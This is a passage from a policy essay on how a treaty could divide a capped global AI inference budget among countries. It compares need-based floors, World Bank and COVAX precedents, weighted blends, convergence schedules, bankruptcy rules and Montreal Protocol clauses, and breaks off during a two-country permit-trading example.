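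The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an AGI project modeled on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A group of democracies would build it together and ban large training runs elsewhere. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the votes, and the other founding members would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, half divided equally among them and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, though only countries would get votes.

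MacAskill's shares depend on investment and bargaining, and he gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would not join otherwise. Intelsat's 1964 interim agreement also gave the United States a majority, which eroded under a later rule based on use. The equity he proposes is a share of a project's returns and a say in its decisions, so it would not directly entitle anyone to run inference. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified for the 10 percent, sub-Saharan Africa would receive about 2 percent of the equity, close to its share of world output at market prices.

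Use-based shares worked for Intelsat partly because the system kept growing. Members could send more traffic each year, and Comsat's percentage fell without it having to give up calls. Members also had little reason to inflate their traffic, because they paid for it. Under a fixed inference cap, a country that already uses all its permits cannot increase its use, however fast its economy grows. In the ten-year example, if both economies used every permit, a rule based on use would keep B at 20 units, while the output rule would raise it to 26.9.

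## What if national shares follow need?

A need rule would put a clinic in Malawi ahead of an advertising agency in Chicago, which an output rule would favor. But negotiators would have to agree on what need means, and it has at least three possible meanings. It can mean the minimum amount of inference people require for essential services, the size of a shortage that AI could help make up (such as a lack of doctors or teachers), or low income. These definitions don't always favor the same countries. Cuba, for example, has very little money but more doctors per person than almost any other country.

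### Essential use and luxury use

The idea of an essential minimum comes from the climate debate. In the early 1990s many economists wanted to cut greenhouse gases wherever cuts cost least. The philosopher Henry Shue objected that this ignores what the emissions are for. Draining a poor farmer's rice paddy, which gives off methane, might cost less than taking luxury cars off the road, but the farmer needs the rice. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), Shue separated emissions people need for survival or a decent life from those they could give up without serious harm, and gave the first kind priority.

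Emissions count as subsistence emissions if they serve a vital interest and there is no reasonable way to serve it with fewer. The same test works for inference. A midwife with no doctor within reach passes it when she asks a model how to treat heavy bleeding, but someone generating a holiday video does not. If a small model answers the midwife as well as a large one, only the amount of computing the small model needs is essential.

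Every country has some essential uses of AI, including rich countries, where it may help dispatch ambulances. A test based on need could even favor rich countries, because a hospital that has rebuilt its triage around AI cannot easily do without it, while a hospital that never had AI is already managing, perhaps badly. Climate ethics has the same problem with suburbs where nobody can get to work without a car. Negotiators could avoid it by asking how much inference people need to reach a decent standard of service, instead of how much they depend on now.

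Shue's priority is also more compelling for emissions than for inference. People have always needed food and heat, but hardly anyone used a chatbot before late 2022. Probably little of today's inference is essential, so putting that part first would leave most of the cap to divide by some other rule.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose everyone on earth could use 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, or about 7,500 English words. If an H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second when it serves many users at once, and runs at half its capacity on average because demand rises and falls, the world would need about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or 9.4 units of a 100-unit cap. Sub-Saharan Africa would need 1.4 units, 14 times what it has now. But the result depends heavily on which model people are entitled to use. If that model needs ten times as much compute to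 run, the same minimum would take 94 units.

### A floor of one quarter of the average

A simpler method sets the minimum as a fraction of the world average and leaves governments to decide what is essential. Suppose every row of the common table is guaranteed a quarter of an equal share per person, or one H100-equivalent for every 1,600 people or so. Rows that hold less than this get the floor, and the others shrink in proportion to their present capacity until the total is 100:

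floor = 0.25 × cap × (the row's population ÷ the world's population)

India, Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa are below their floors, which total 8.9 units. Raising them to those floors leaves 91.1 units for the other five rows, which now hold 98.4, so each of those five keeps 92.6 percent of its capacity.

| | Capacity now (units) | Floor (units) | Share after the floor (units) | Change (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
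| United States | 72 | 1.05 | 66.7 | −5.3 |
| China | 10 | 4.25 | 9.3 | −0.7 |
| European Union | 4 | 1.4 | 3.7 | −0.3 |
| India | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | +3.5 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 2 | 0.15 | 1.85 | −0.15 |
| Brazil | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | +3.65 |
| Rest of the world | 10.4 | 9.25 | 9.6 | −0.8 |

The floor would cut American capacity by only 7 percent but lower the ratio of American to sub-Saharan African capacity per person from about 2,600 to about 63. American companies would idle chips worth roughly $37 billion at Colossus prices, compared with $475 billion under the population rule. If no country could trade permits, about 93 of the 100 units would still be in use.

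The last row understates the incumbents' losses, because it combines rich and poor countries and meets the floor only on average. Suppose that poorer countries account for 32 of the row's 37 percentage points of population and together hold 1.5 units. Raising those countries to the floor too would cut the American share to about 62 units, so a treaty that applied the floor to each country would take about twice as much from the incumbents as the table shows.

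A country that depends on the floor can run no more inference than the floor allows. India's 4.5 units would cover only about a quarter of its announced giant projects. Brazil would gain almost nothing and could run less than a tenth of its announced giant projects. The floor helps poor countries that are building little the most, and it does not settle what fast-growing economies should get.

### Shortages of doctors and teachers

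Measuring need by shortages gives much larger numbers. UNESCO estimates that the world must recruit 44 million primary and secondary teachers by 2030, 15 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. If shares followed that shortage, the region would get 34 units. The World Health Organization (WHO) expects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, roughly half of it in Africa. Shares based on that shortage would give Africa about 50 units.

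The choice of indicator therefore matters far more than errors in the data. Sub-Saharan Africa could claim 1.4 units based on a minimum amount of text, 3.75 under the floor or 34 based on its shortage of teachers, and each figure would be a defensible measure of need.

Neither shortage measures how much AI could help. A tutoring program may be useful to a pupil who has a phone and a teacher to set the work, but it cannot keep order in a class of 80, and no model can deliver a baby. A formula would need the benefit from each extra unit of inference in each country, which nobody has estimated. Basing shares on shortages can also reward neglect. More than half of the 44 million teachers in UNESCO's estimate would replace those who leave the profession, so a government could claim a larger share if its low pay drove teachers out.

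### The World Bank's formula for its poorest borrowers

Low income is easier to measure, and one institution already allocates money by a formula that includes it. The International Development Association (IDA) is the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, with 78 eligible borrowers. Its latest three-year round is worth $100 billion, of which the formula distributes about $58 billion. The International Development Association's *Additions to IDA Resources* (2025) gives the current exponents:

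allocation ∝ (performance rating)^3 × population × (income per person)^−0.125

The exponent on income is so small that need, measured this way, hardly affects the result. A country ten times poorer than another gets only a third more per person. The performance rating has a much larger effect, since a country rated 4 gets 2.4 times as much per person as one rated 3.

World Bank staff score each country from 1 to 6 on 16 criteria. Public administration, budgeting, property rights, tax collection and corruption make up 68 percent of the final rating, economic and social policy 24 percent, and the state of the country's existing World Bank projects 8 percent. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026) traces this approach to research that found aid raises growth only where policies are sound. The Bank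 has since reduced the exponent on the rating in its allocation formula from 4 to 3 to send more money to the poorest countries.

The International Development Association's *IDA Resource Allocation Index* covers only eligible borrowers, so applying the formula to the common table requires invented ratings. The table below uses two sets, one that gives every row the same rating and one that assumes a 5 for the United States and the European Union, a 3 for sub-Saharan Africa and a 4 for everyone else. Both versions take income per person from the market GDP column.

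| | Share by population (units) | World Bank formula, equal ratings (units) | World Bank formula, assumed ratings (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| China | 17 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| European Union | 5.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| India | 18 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brazil | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| Rest of the world | 37 | 35.2 | 36.4 |

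With equal ratings, the formula is close to the population rule, and the American cut would be just as hard to negotiate. With the assumed ratings, sub-Saharan Africa loses more than half of its share and an American gets nearly three times as much as a person in the region, even though the formula is meant to help the poor. IDA avoids this by excluding rich countries, and a treaty could do the same by applying the formula only to a portion of the cap reserved for poor countries.

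IDA has also had to correct the formula's results. Every borrower gets at least about $20 million a year, whatever its population. Countries in or near conflict tend to have low ratings, so they can receive extra money, which averaged 37 percent of the recipients' commitments in recent rounds. IDA also limits each large borrower that can get other World Bank loans to 7 percent of the money for countries. A similar limit on national shares would cut India's 20.5 units to 7. If a country cannot commit all its money, IDA usually gives the rest to others in the last year of the round. A treaty could do the same with unused inference.

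In January 2026, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group began reviewing, among other things, how needs-based IDA's allocations are. The group notes that borrowers and donors have argued over the balance between need and performance since IDA began.

Under this formula, governments would gain more from lobbying over ratings than from misreporting income. Nigeria's 89 percent GDP revision would have lowered its allocation by only about 8 percent, all else equal, while raising a rating from 3 to 3.3 would increase an allocation by a third. Ratings are vulnerable to such pressure. In 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its annual ranking of countries' business rules, after finding irregularities in the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. IDA's borrowers accept being rated because they receive money in return. An inference treaty would restrict what states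 may do with their own chips, and few would let outsiders' ratings of their public administration determine how strict their limits are.

Some treaties account for need by giving countries more time to comply instead of a larger share. The Montreal Protocol, for example, gave developing countries an extra ten years.

### COVAX and the order of priority

COVAX was the largest recent attempt to distribute a scarce good partly by need. WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and CEPI, which funds vaccine development, set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world, and it closed at the end of 2023. WHO planned to start by giving every participating country doses for the same share of its population, first about 3 percent, for health workers, and then up to 20 percent, enough for most old people and others at high risk. After that, WHO would set the order by need and send more doses to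 countries where the virus was spreading fastest and hospitals were weakest.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and others objected in 2020 that the 20 percent phase ignored need, because a country with almost no cases would get the same proportion as one with overflowing hospitals. But WHO's choice was easier to explain and check, and it gave rich countries a reason to join, since they would get doses too.

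COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021. Its first shipment reached Ghana on February 24 of that year, 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. It passed 1 billion doses only in January 2022, and had delivered nearly 2 billion to 146 countries and territories by the time it closed.

The delay happened mainly because rich countries had signed their own contracts with the same manufacturers in 2020. By the end of that year, countries with about a sixth of the world's people had reserved more than half of the expected doses, and Canada had enough for about five times its population. COVAX raised most of its money later, so its orders were behind theirs in the queue. It also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and in March 2021 India held back exports as its own cases rose sharply. At the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income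 countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

The needs-based phase never ran as planned. In the autumn of 2021, COVAX sent one round of doses only to countries with low coverage. Then supply overtook demand, and from early 2022 COVAX mostly sent countries the doses they asked for. By then, many countries could not use the doses that arrived. In December 2021 alone, poor countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mainly because the vaccines were about to expire.

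COVAX's order of priority applied only to the doses that COVAX bought, about one in seven of those given worldwide. An inference cap would cover all inference, so a rich country could not get around the allocation by signing a private contract for more serving capacity. But a share of the cap is only permission to run chips. Nigeria would still have to buy the chips from the same few manufacturers as American companies, and those companies would keep placing bulk orders for training, which the cap does not limit. To keep countries below the floor from ending up at the back of the line, as COVAX did, a treaty would have to reserve some chip production for them or make incumbents transfer chips they may no longer use for serving.

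### What AI proposals offer poorer countries

The published proposals for sharing AI's benefits rely mostly on voluntary help and do not assign shares of a limited total. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides the options by what rich countries or companies would share: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money. For computing, it suggests a common pool modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with access granted by agreed criteria such as a user's location and purpose. Governments, charities or companies could also subsidize cloud computing for developers in poor countries.

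They see five general problems with sharing AI. Sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, and hard to arrange because the interests involved conflict. It could also put dangerous capabilities in more hands, work against leading states' strategic aims, or give those states a means of coercion. A binding cap would weaken the first objection, since markets could no longer expand supply to meet demand, but coercion would remain a serious worry.

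At a 2025 United Nations forum on internet governance, Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, proposed a "Gavi for AI". Gavi has pooled vaccine purchases for poor countries since 2000. Steibel described three groups within it, one to raise and account for the money, one to decide what to buy, and one to decide how to share it out. This division of work could also suit a pool of computing. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) also reports Steibel's figure of 0.2 percent for Brazil's share of world computing power, less than half the 0.5 units assumed in the common table. If the lower figure is right, the floor would give Brazil 0.45 extra units instead of 0.15.

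Funding so far is small. A Canadian official told the panel that Canada and Britain had committed $10 million to a network for more equal access to computing. At the price of Colossus's hardware, $10 million would buy fewer than 300 H100-equivalents, while sub-Saharan Africa's floor is 750,000.

The United Nations is working on AI capacity, but none of this work sets national quotas. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, led to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Dennis and colleagues suggest the dialogue as a possible place to discuss benefit sharing. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also called for a voluntary fund of $3 billion for skills, data and computing in developing countries. If the fund spent everything on chips, it could buy about 0.43 units, roughly a ninth of sub-Saharan Africa's floor.

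### A quota or free access

Perhaps poor countries do not need a share. It makes no difference to a midwife in Malawi whether the chip that produces her answer is in Lilongwe or Virginia. Companies already offer free versions of their models in most countries. An OpenAI representative on the panel said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by June 2025, and described adding AI to WhatsApp so that people with poor connections could use it. Free access also reaches people sooner than a quota, because a country may need years to build a data center that can use its quota.

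The cap makes this alternative less reliable. While capacity can grow, a company loses little by serving people who do not pay. Under a binding cap, each free answer uses capacity that a paying customer would have bought, so free users would probably be the first to lose service. Their governments would have no claim against a foreign company that dropped them. Dennis and colleagues count a provider's ability to adjust or withdraw access as needed among the advantages of cloud computing, but for a country that relies on that access, it is the main risk.

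A treaty could require free access. The United States could keep running the 5.3 units it would otherwise idle to make room for the floor, and reserve them for essential services in countries below the floor, with an auditor checking the logs. Those countries could use the capacity at once, without needing their own chips or power stations. But they would depend on American operators, and on an official definition of essential use that companies would have an incentive to stretch. The recipients should therefore keep the legal right to the units, so that they could move the work to their own data centers once these were built.

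Neither a quota nor free access helps people who are offline. Only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023, and one study cited by Dennis and colleagues found that 47 percent of the region's urban residents were online, compared with 12 percent of rural residents. A rural clinic without a connection would benefit most from a cell tower and reliable electricity, which no division of an inference cap would provide.

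## Can one formula combine several rules?

Depending on the rule, the American share would range from 4.2 to 72 units, and sub-Saharan Africa's from 0.1 to 15. Climate researchers faced the same conflict and published several formulas that combine rules. They wrote these formulas for carbon dioxide, but the arithmetic also works for computing capacity.

### A weighted average

The simplest mixture is a weighted average of existing shares and population shares. Raupach and Davis (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, used it to divide the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit before warming passes a limit such as 2°C:

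share = (1 − w) × existing share + w × population share

The weight w runs from 0 (pure grandfathering) to 1 (an equal share per person). The table applies the formula to the cap of 100 units. Its last column adds market GDP and weights all three measures equally.

| | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | One-third each: capacity, population, market GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 55.1 | 38.1 | 4.2 | 34.1 |
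| China | 10 | 11.8 | 13.5 | 17 | 14.7 |
| European Union | 4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| India | 1 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Brazil | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 15 | 5.6 |
| Rest of the world | 10.4 | 17.1 | 23.7 | 37 | 25.8 |

Each increase of 0.1 in w lowers the United States' allocation by 6.8 units, equivalent to about $47 billion of hardware at Colossus prices. It raises India's allocation by 1.7 units and sub-Saharan Africa's by 1.5. A country with the world's average capacity per person would get the same share at every value of w. The European Union is closest to that average, so the choice of w barely affects its share. It would gain much more from adding output to the formula.

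Raupach and Davis found that replacing emissions with GDP changed their results only moderately, because rich countries also emit a lot. The distribution of chips among countries follows GDP much less closely, so chips would give negotiators dividing inference a third measure to argue about.

With carbon, a blend helped poor regions a great deal and burdened rich ones moderately. Moving from w = 0 to w = 0.5 raised North America's required yearly rate of emissions cuts by about 30 percent and lowered Africa's by about 70 percent. Low values of w have a similar effect on inference. At w = 0.05, the United States would lose less than 5 percent of its capacity, and sub-Saharan Africa would have eight times as much as now. But the United States has a far larger share of the world's chips than North America had of its emissions, so it would lose proportionally more at w = 0.5. Its share of inference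 would fall by 47 percent, whereas North America's share of the carbon quota fell by just over a third, from 19 to 12 percent.

A government can also use the formula to test its own demands. If the United States asked for 50 units, w would be 0.32 and India would get 6.5. If India asked for 12 units, w would be 0.65 and the United States would get 28. Raupach and Davis recommend this kind of check, in which a country asks whether it could accept the result if every other country followed the same principle.

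A blend helps the poorest countries less efficiently than a floor does. The floor of a quarter of an equal share per person reduced the United States' allocation by 5.3 units. A blend that reduced it by the same amount would have a w of about 0.08. India would get 2.3 units instead of 4.5, and sub-Saharan Africa 1.3 instead of 3.75, because the blend also gives units to China, the European Union and the rest of the world.

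### Convergence by an agreed date

Governments could also raise w from 0 to 1 on a timetable. The Global Commons Institute conceived this plan in the early 1990s, according to WordDisk's *Contraction and Convergence*. Contraction means cutting total emissions to a safe level, and convergence means moving every country to the same emissions per person. *Convergence formula*, a guide to an interactive climate model, calls the date when shares become equal the "convergence year". The simplest timetable is a straight line:

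w = years since the start ÷ years from the start to convergence

On a straight-line schedule over ten years, the United States would give up 6.8 units a year. If chips last five years, only about 9 percent would wear out in the first three years, because the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year and about 70 percent of chips are less than a year old. The schedule would cut American capacity by 28 percent in that time, so companies would have to switch off chips that still worked. If American chips were instead spread evenly across ages, 14.4 units would wear out every year, and companies could keep to the schedule by buying fewer replacements.

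Squaring the fraction makes the transition start more slowly. After three of the ten years, w would be 0.09 and the United States would have lost 8.5 percent of its capacity, almost exactly the amount that would have worn out by then. American companies could add almost no new serving chips in those years, but they would not have to idle many old ones. Poorer countries would gain capacity more slowly. In the fifth year, sub-Saharan Africa would have 3.8 units, compared with 7.6 on the straight line.

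Convergence makes the baseline less important. Under grandfathering, a country that wins an extra unit in the baseline dispute keeps it for as long as the cap lasts. Under a linear ten-year convergence, that unit shrinks steadily to zero, so the country gets the equivalent of about five years' use of it.

If governments let the cap grow, the United States would not have to cut its inference. To keep 72 units while its share fell to 4.2 percent, it would need a cap of about 1,700 units in the convergence year. At the recent pace, the world would build that much in about two and a half years, so spreading the growth over ten years would still slow it sharply. Most of the increase would have to come in the last two years, when the American share fell fastest in relative terms. This would not be possible if governments had capped inference because they considered any higher total dangerous.

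The plan also relies on a promise that poor countries will get large shares later in return for accepting small ones at first. The United States would face its deepest cuts near the end, so an American government could benefit from the generous early years and then leave in year seven. A treaty would need penalties to deter that.

### A formula with a limit on losses

Economists Bosetti and Frankel began with what governments might accept politically. In the first stage of their plan for carbon dioxide, China and other developing countries promise only to stay on their expected path, known as "business as usual", while the United States starts cutting below its own. Later, every country gets a target from a formula with three factors:

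- Under the Progressive Reductions Factor, richer countries make larger cuts.
- Under the Latecomer Catch-up Factor, countries that join late gradually make up for the growth in their emissions while they were outside, so that waiting does not pay.
- Under the Gradual Equalization Factor, emissions per person move slowly toward the world average over the century.

They also limit each country's expected cost to 1 percent of its income over the whole period, with later years discounted, and to 5 percent in any single budget period. In a model, an earlier version of the plan kept carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million in 2100 without breaking these limits.

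A simple version for inference multiplies each country's capacity by two of the factors:

raw share = capacity × (relative income)^−0.1 × (relative capacity)^−0.2

Relative income and relative capacity are a country's income and capacity per person, each divided by the world average. The exponents are illustrative. Negotiators would scale the raw shares to add up to 100. The latecomer factor has no effect if every country joins at once. In the last column of the table, no country can lose more than 20 percent in one period.

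| | Capacity now (units) | Formula, one period (units) | With the 20 percent limit (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 50.6 | 57.6 |
| China | 10 | 16.6 | 14.2 |
| European Union | 4 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| India | 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Brazil | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rest of the world | 10.4 | 20.4 | 17.5 |

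China gains three times as much as India because the formula multiplies each country's existing capacity. Sub-Saharan Africa's capacity grows fivefold but reaches only half a unit. This kind of formula suits emissions better than chips, since every country burns some fuel.

Bosetti and Frankel's own limits would give the United States little protection. Even the population rule would idle hardware worth only 1.6 percent of the country's annual output of about $30 trillion, and that would be a one-time loss. The U.S. government would worry more about losing the income and military advantage that AI may bring, and there is no accepted way to price those. A limit on the number of units a country loses would be easier to apply.

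The first stage of their plan does not carry over well either. Under business as usual, computing grows more than threefold a year, which no fixed cap could accommodate. A business-as-usual stage would also favor countries with large announced projects, such as India, over sub-Saharan Africa, which has few.

### Dividing an estate that is too small

Game theorists treat this kind of conflict as a bankruptcy, in which the claims add up to more than the estate. The Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law, gives an example with three creditors who are owed 100, 200 and 300. They get equal amounts from an estate of 100, and 50, 75 and 75 from an estate of 200. From an estate of 300 they get 50, 100 and 150, in proportion to their claims. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* traces about 1,500 years of debate over the rule behind these divisions, which the mathematicians Robert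 Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out in the 1980s.

Negotiators could apply their rule or one of three simpler ones to an inference cap:

- Proportional: every country gets the same percentage of its claim.
- Equal awards: every country gets the same amount, except that none gets more than it claimed.
- Equal losses: every country gets its claim minus the same amount, except that none goes below zero.
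- Talmud: if the cap is less than half of all claims, countries divide it by equal awards, using half of each claim. If it is more, each country gets half its claim, and the rest is divided by equal losses on the other halves.

Suppose that three countries claim 90, 50 and 10 units of a 100-unit cap.

| | Claim (units) | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
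| Country A | 90 | 60 | 45 | 70 | 67.5 |
| Country B | 50 | 33.3 | 45 | 30 | 27.5 |
| Country C | 10 | 6.7 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Under equal awards, C gets its whole claim because 10 is less than a third of the cap, and A and B split the other 90 equally. Under equal losses, the countries share a shortage of 50. An equal split would take 16.7 from each, but C claims only 10, so it loses all of that and A and B lose 20 each. Under the Talmud rule, the countries first get half their claims, which are 45, 25 and 5, leaving 25 units. Applying equal losses to the other halves of their claims gives A 22.5 of these units and B 2.5.

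Gimenez-Gomez, Teixido-Figueras and Vilella (2016), in *The global carbon budget*, applied these rules to four groups of countries. They based the claims on a scenario of high fuel use, in which the world would emit 2,736 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050. With a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, the rich countries would get between 250 and 290 billion under every rule. The choice of rule mattered far more to the former communist countries, which had the smallest claim. They would get 110 billion under the proportional rule, 250 billion under equal awards, nothing under equal losses and 150 billion under the Talmud rule.

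They then tested the rules against seven principles. One is that a country with a larger claim should not get less than one with a smaller claim. Another is that dividing the budget should give the same result as dividing the shortage. Only the Talmud rule satisfied all seven.

Two of the same researchers reached a different result in a follow-up. In *The allocation of CO2 emissions as a claims problem*, Duro, Giménez-Gómez and Vilella (2018) compared seven rules for five regions, using a longer and partly different list of principles. The Talmud rule failed two of the new principles, which concern what happens when negotiators later revise the budget. They also tested whether each rule would produce less inequality than the actual distribution of emissions in 2010. Equal awards usually did best, along with a rule that guarantees every region a minimum and divides the rest in proportion to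 the remaining claims. The different result suggests that the choice of principles determines which rule is best, and governments would disagree about the principles too.

Both studies also count each region as one claimant, whatever its population. In the earlier study, with a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, the equal awards rule gave Asia as much as the former communist countries, which have far fewer people. Duro and colleagues acknowledge that dividing equally among groups of such different sizes may not be desirable.

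For inference, countries would dispute the claims themselves. Gimenez-Gomez and colleagues expect each country to justify its claim by whichever criterion favors it most. The next table therefore sets each row's claim to the largest amount it would get under existing capacity, population, market GDP or PPP GDP. The claims add up to 184.6 units.

| | Claim (units) and its basis | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
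|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72, capacity | 39.0 | 16.1 | 58.7 | 43.7 |
| China | 20, PPP GDP | 10.8 | 16.1 | 6.7 | 10 |
| European Union | 18, market GDP | 9.8 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 9 |
| India | 18, population | 9.8 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 9 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 2, capacity | 1.1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Brazil | 2.6, population | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15, population | 8.1 | 15 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
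| Rest of the world | 37, population | 20.0 | 16.1 | 23.7 | 18.5 |

For the United States, India and sub-Saharan Africa, the proportional result is close to the blend with w = 0.5. But a country can increase its share under the proportional rule by exaggerating its claim. If India doubled its claim to 36 units, its share would rise from 9.8 to 17.8 under the proportional rule and from 4.7 to 19.4 under equal losses. Its share under equal awards would not change, because its claim already exceeds the common amount.

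A different weakness of equal awards is that the result depends on how countries are grouped. If the rest of the world negotiated as two equal blocs, the American share would fall from 16.1 units to 13.6, even though no country's population or chips had changed. If all 193 members of the United Nations claimed separately, the result would be nearly the same as under the equal ceiling per country, which gave India and Estonia the same limit.

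### How the Montreal Protocol combined rules

Governments have already adopted one combination of these rules in the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. The table lists its main clauses, mostly from the original text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and a possible counterpart to each for serving capacity.

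| | Montreal Protocol | Possible clause on serving capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Consumption stays at the 1986 level at first, then falls to 80 percent of it from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998 | Incumbents keep their capacity from a past year, then cut it in dated steps |
| Plants under construction | A country may count plants it had begun or contracted for before the treaty, if it finishes them by the end of 1990 and its consumption stays within 0.5 kg per person | A country may count data centers it had already contracted for, up to a limit per person |
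| Developing countries | Those using less than 0.3 kg per person may comply ten years late if they stay within that amount | Countries with little capacity may keep building for ten years, up to a limit per person |
| Baseline after the delay | The average for 1995–1997 or 0.3 kg per person, whichever is lower | A later baseline with the same limit per person |
| Transfers | A country that made less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986 may transfer production to another country or receive it, within their combined limits | Small holders may pool their allowances at one site |
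| Money | A fund, added in 1990, pays developing countries' extra costs of complying | Incumbents help pay for chips, power and connections |

The 0.3-kilogram threshold was roughly a quarter of what Americans then used per person. The same fraction would be far too generous for inference, because American capacity per person is 17 times the world average. It would let India alone claim 77 of the 100 units. A threshold of half the world average, or one H100-equivalent for every 800 people, would let India build up to 9 units, sub-Saharan Africa 7.5 and Brazil 1.3.

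China would fall below that threshold if it had fewer than 8.5 units, which is within the range of estimates. It might then gain more by hiding its smuggled chips than by declaring them, since a low count would qualify it for the ten-year delay.

The allowance for plants under construction suited the Soviet Union, which had already included new factories in its five-year plan. Only countries without the ten-year delay could use the allowance. If negotiators kept the same ratio between the two limits, China could count unfinished sites until it reached about 14 units. The Gulf states could not count any of theirs, because their capacity per person is already more than three times the world average.

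The rule for the later baseline would discourage a race to build. India would gain nothing from building more than 9 units before its baseline years, just as a developing country gained nothing from consuming more than 0.3 kilograms per person before 1995.

The protocol did not divide a fixed total, however. When a poor country used more CFCs during its ten-year delay, no other country had to use less. Under a 100-unit cap, the incumbents would have to cut their capacity before others could grow. If the United States, China, the European Union and the Gulf states cut theirs to 80 percent, they would free 17.6 units. The countries in the other rows could then grow from 12 units to 29.6, which is less than the 36 that their limits per person would allow. A cut to 50 percent would free more than enough for them to reach those limits.

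Under the Montreal Protocol's voting rules, the cut to 50 percent was to take effect unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Tightening the limits further required a two-thirds majority representing at least half of total consumption. Such adjustments bind every member without new ratification. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, members agreed on one set in Copenhagen in November 1992, and it took effect the following September. If votes on an inference cap followed the same rules, the United States, with 72 percent of capacity, could block any new tightening but could not cancel a scheduled cut without the support of most other members.

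The 1987 treaty also let members of a regional bloc meet their consumption limits jointly. A similar rule for AI inference would keep the European Union from being split, as it was by the American chip ceilings. The amended treaty, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, lets some countries transfer consumption allowances as well as production allowances. A clause like this could let small African states share one data center, with each state's allowance covering part of it.

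The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol offered developing countries only technical assistance and general promises of aid. Governments created the Multilateral Fund in 1990, after India and China made clear that they wanted help with the costs before joining. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. By comparison, the chips needed to raise sub-Saharan Africa to the floor of 3.75 units would cost about $26 billion at Colossus prices, not including power lines.

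The comparison fails mainly because CFCs had substitutes, so chemical companies could sell replacements and people still had working refrigerators. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in industrialized countries by 2000, so national shares mattered for only a few years. Under an inference cap, the shares would matter for as long as the cap lasted. Better software comes closest to a substitute, since it gets more answers out of each unit. But if it doubled the output of every chip, a country with 72 units would gain 72 times as much as a country with one.

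## Does the split matter if permits can be traded or models served from abroad?

A population rule would leave the United States with permits for 4.2 of its 72 units and give sub-Saharan Africa permits for 15 units, though it has chips for only 0.1. If African governments could sell their permits, American companies would buy them and keep most of their chips running. The split would then determine who pays whom for permits, but it might not affect where chips run.

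In a market for pollution permits, a company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it, so using it costs as much as buying one. Permits therefore end up with whoever values them most, regardless of who held them first. Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011). It requires that no trader is large enough to move the price, that trading costs are low, that traders try to minimize their costs, and that their current behavior doesn't affect how many permits they are allocated later. Hahn and Stavins found support for the property in some past permit schemes but not all.

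### A market with two countries

Suppose a treaty caps two countries at 400,000 H100-equivalents in total. Country A is rich and has 100 million people, and country B is poor and has 300 million. Each permit allows one H100-equivalent to serve users for a year. If the treaty divides permits equally per person, A gets 100,000 and B gets 300,000.

Companies serve their best-paying customers first, so each extra permit is worth less than the last. In A, the first permit is worth $20,000 a year after paying for the chip and its electricity, and the value falls by $50 for every thousand permits in use. In B, the first permit is worth $10,000 a year, and the value falls at the same rate. Without trade, companies in A would pay up to $15,000 a year for one more permit, while B would run out of profitable uses at 200,000 permits and leave the other 100,000 unused.

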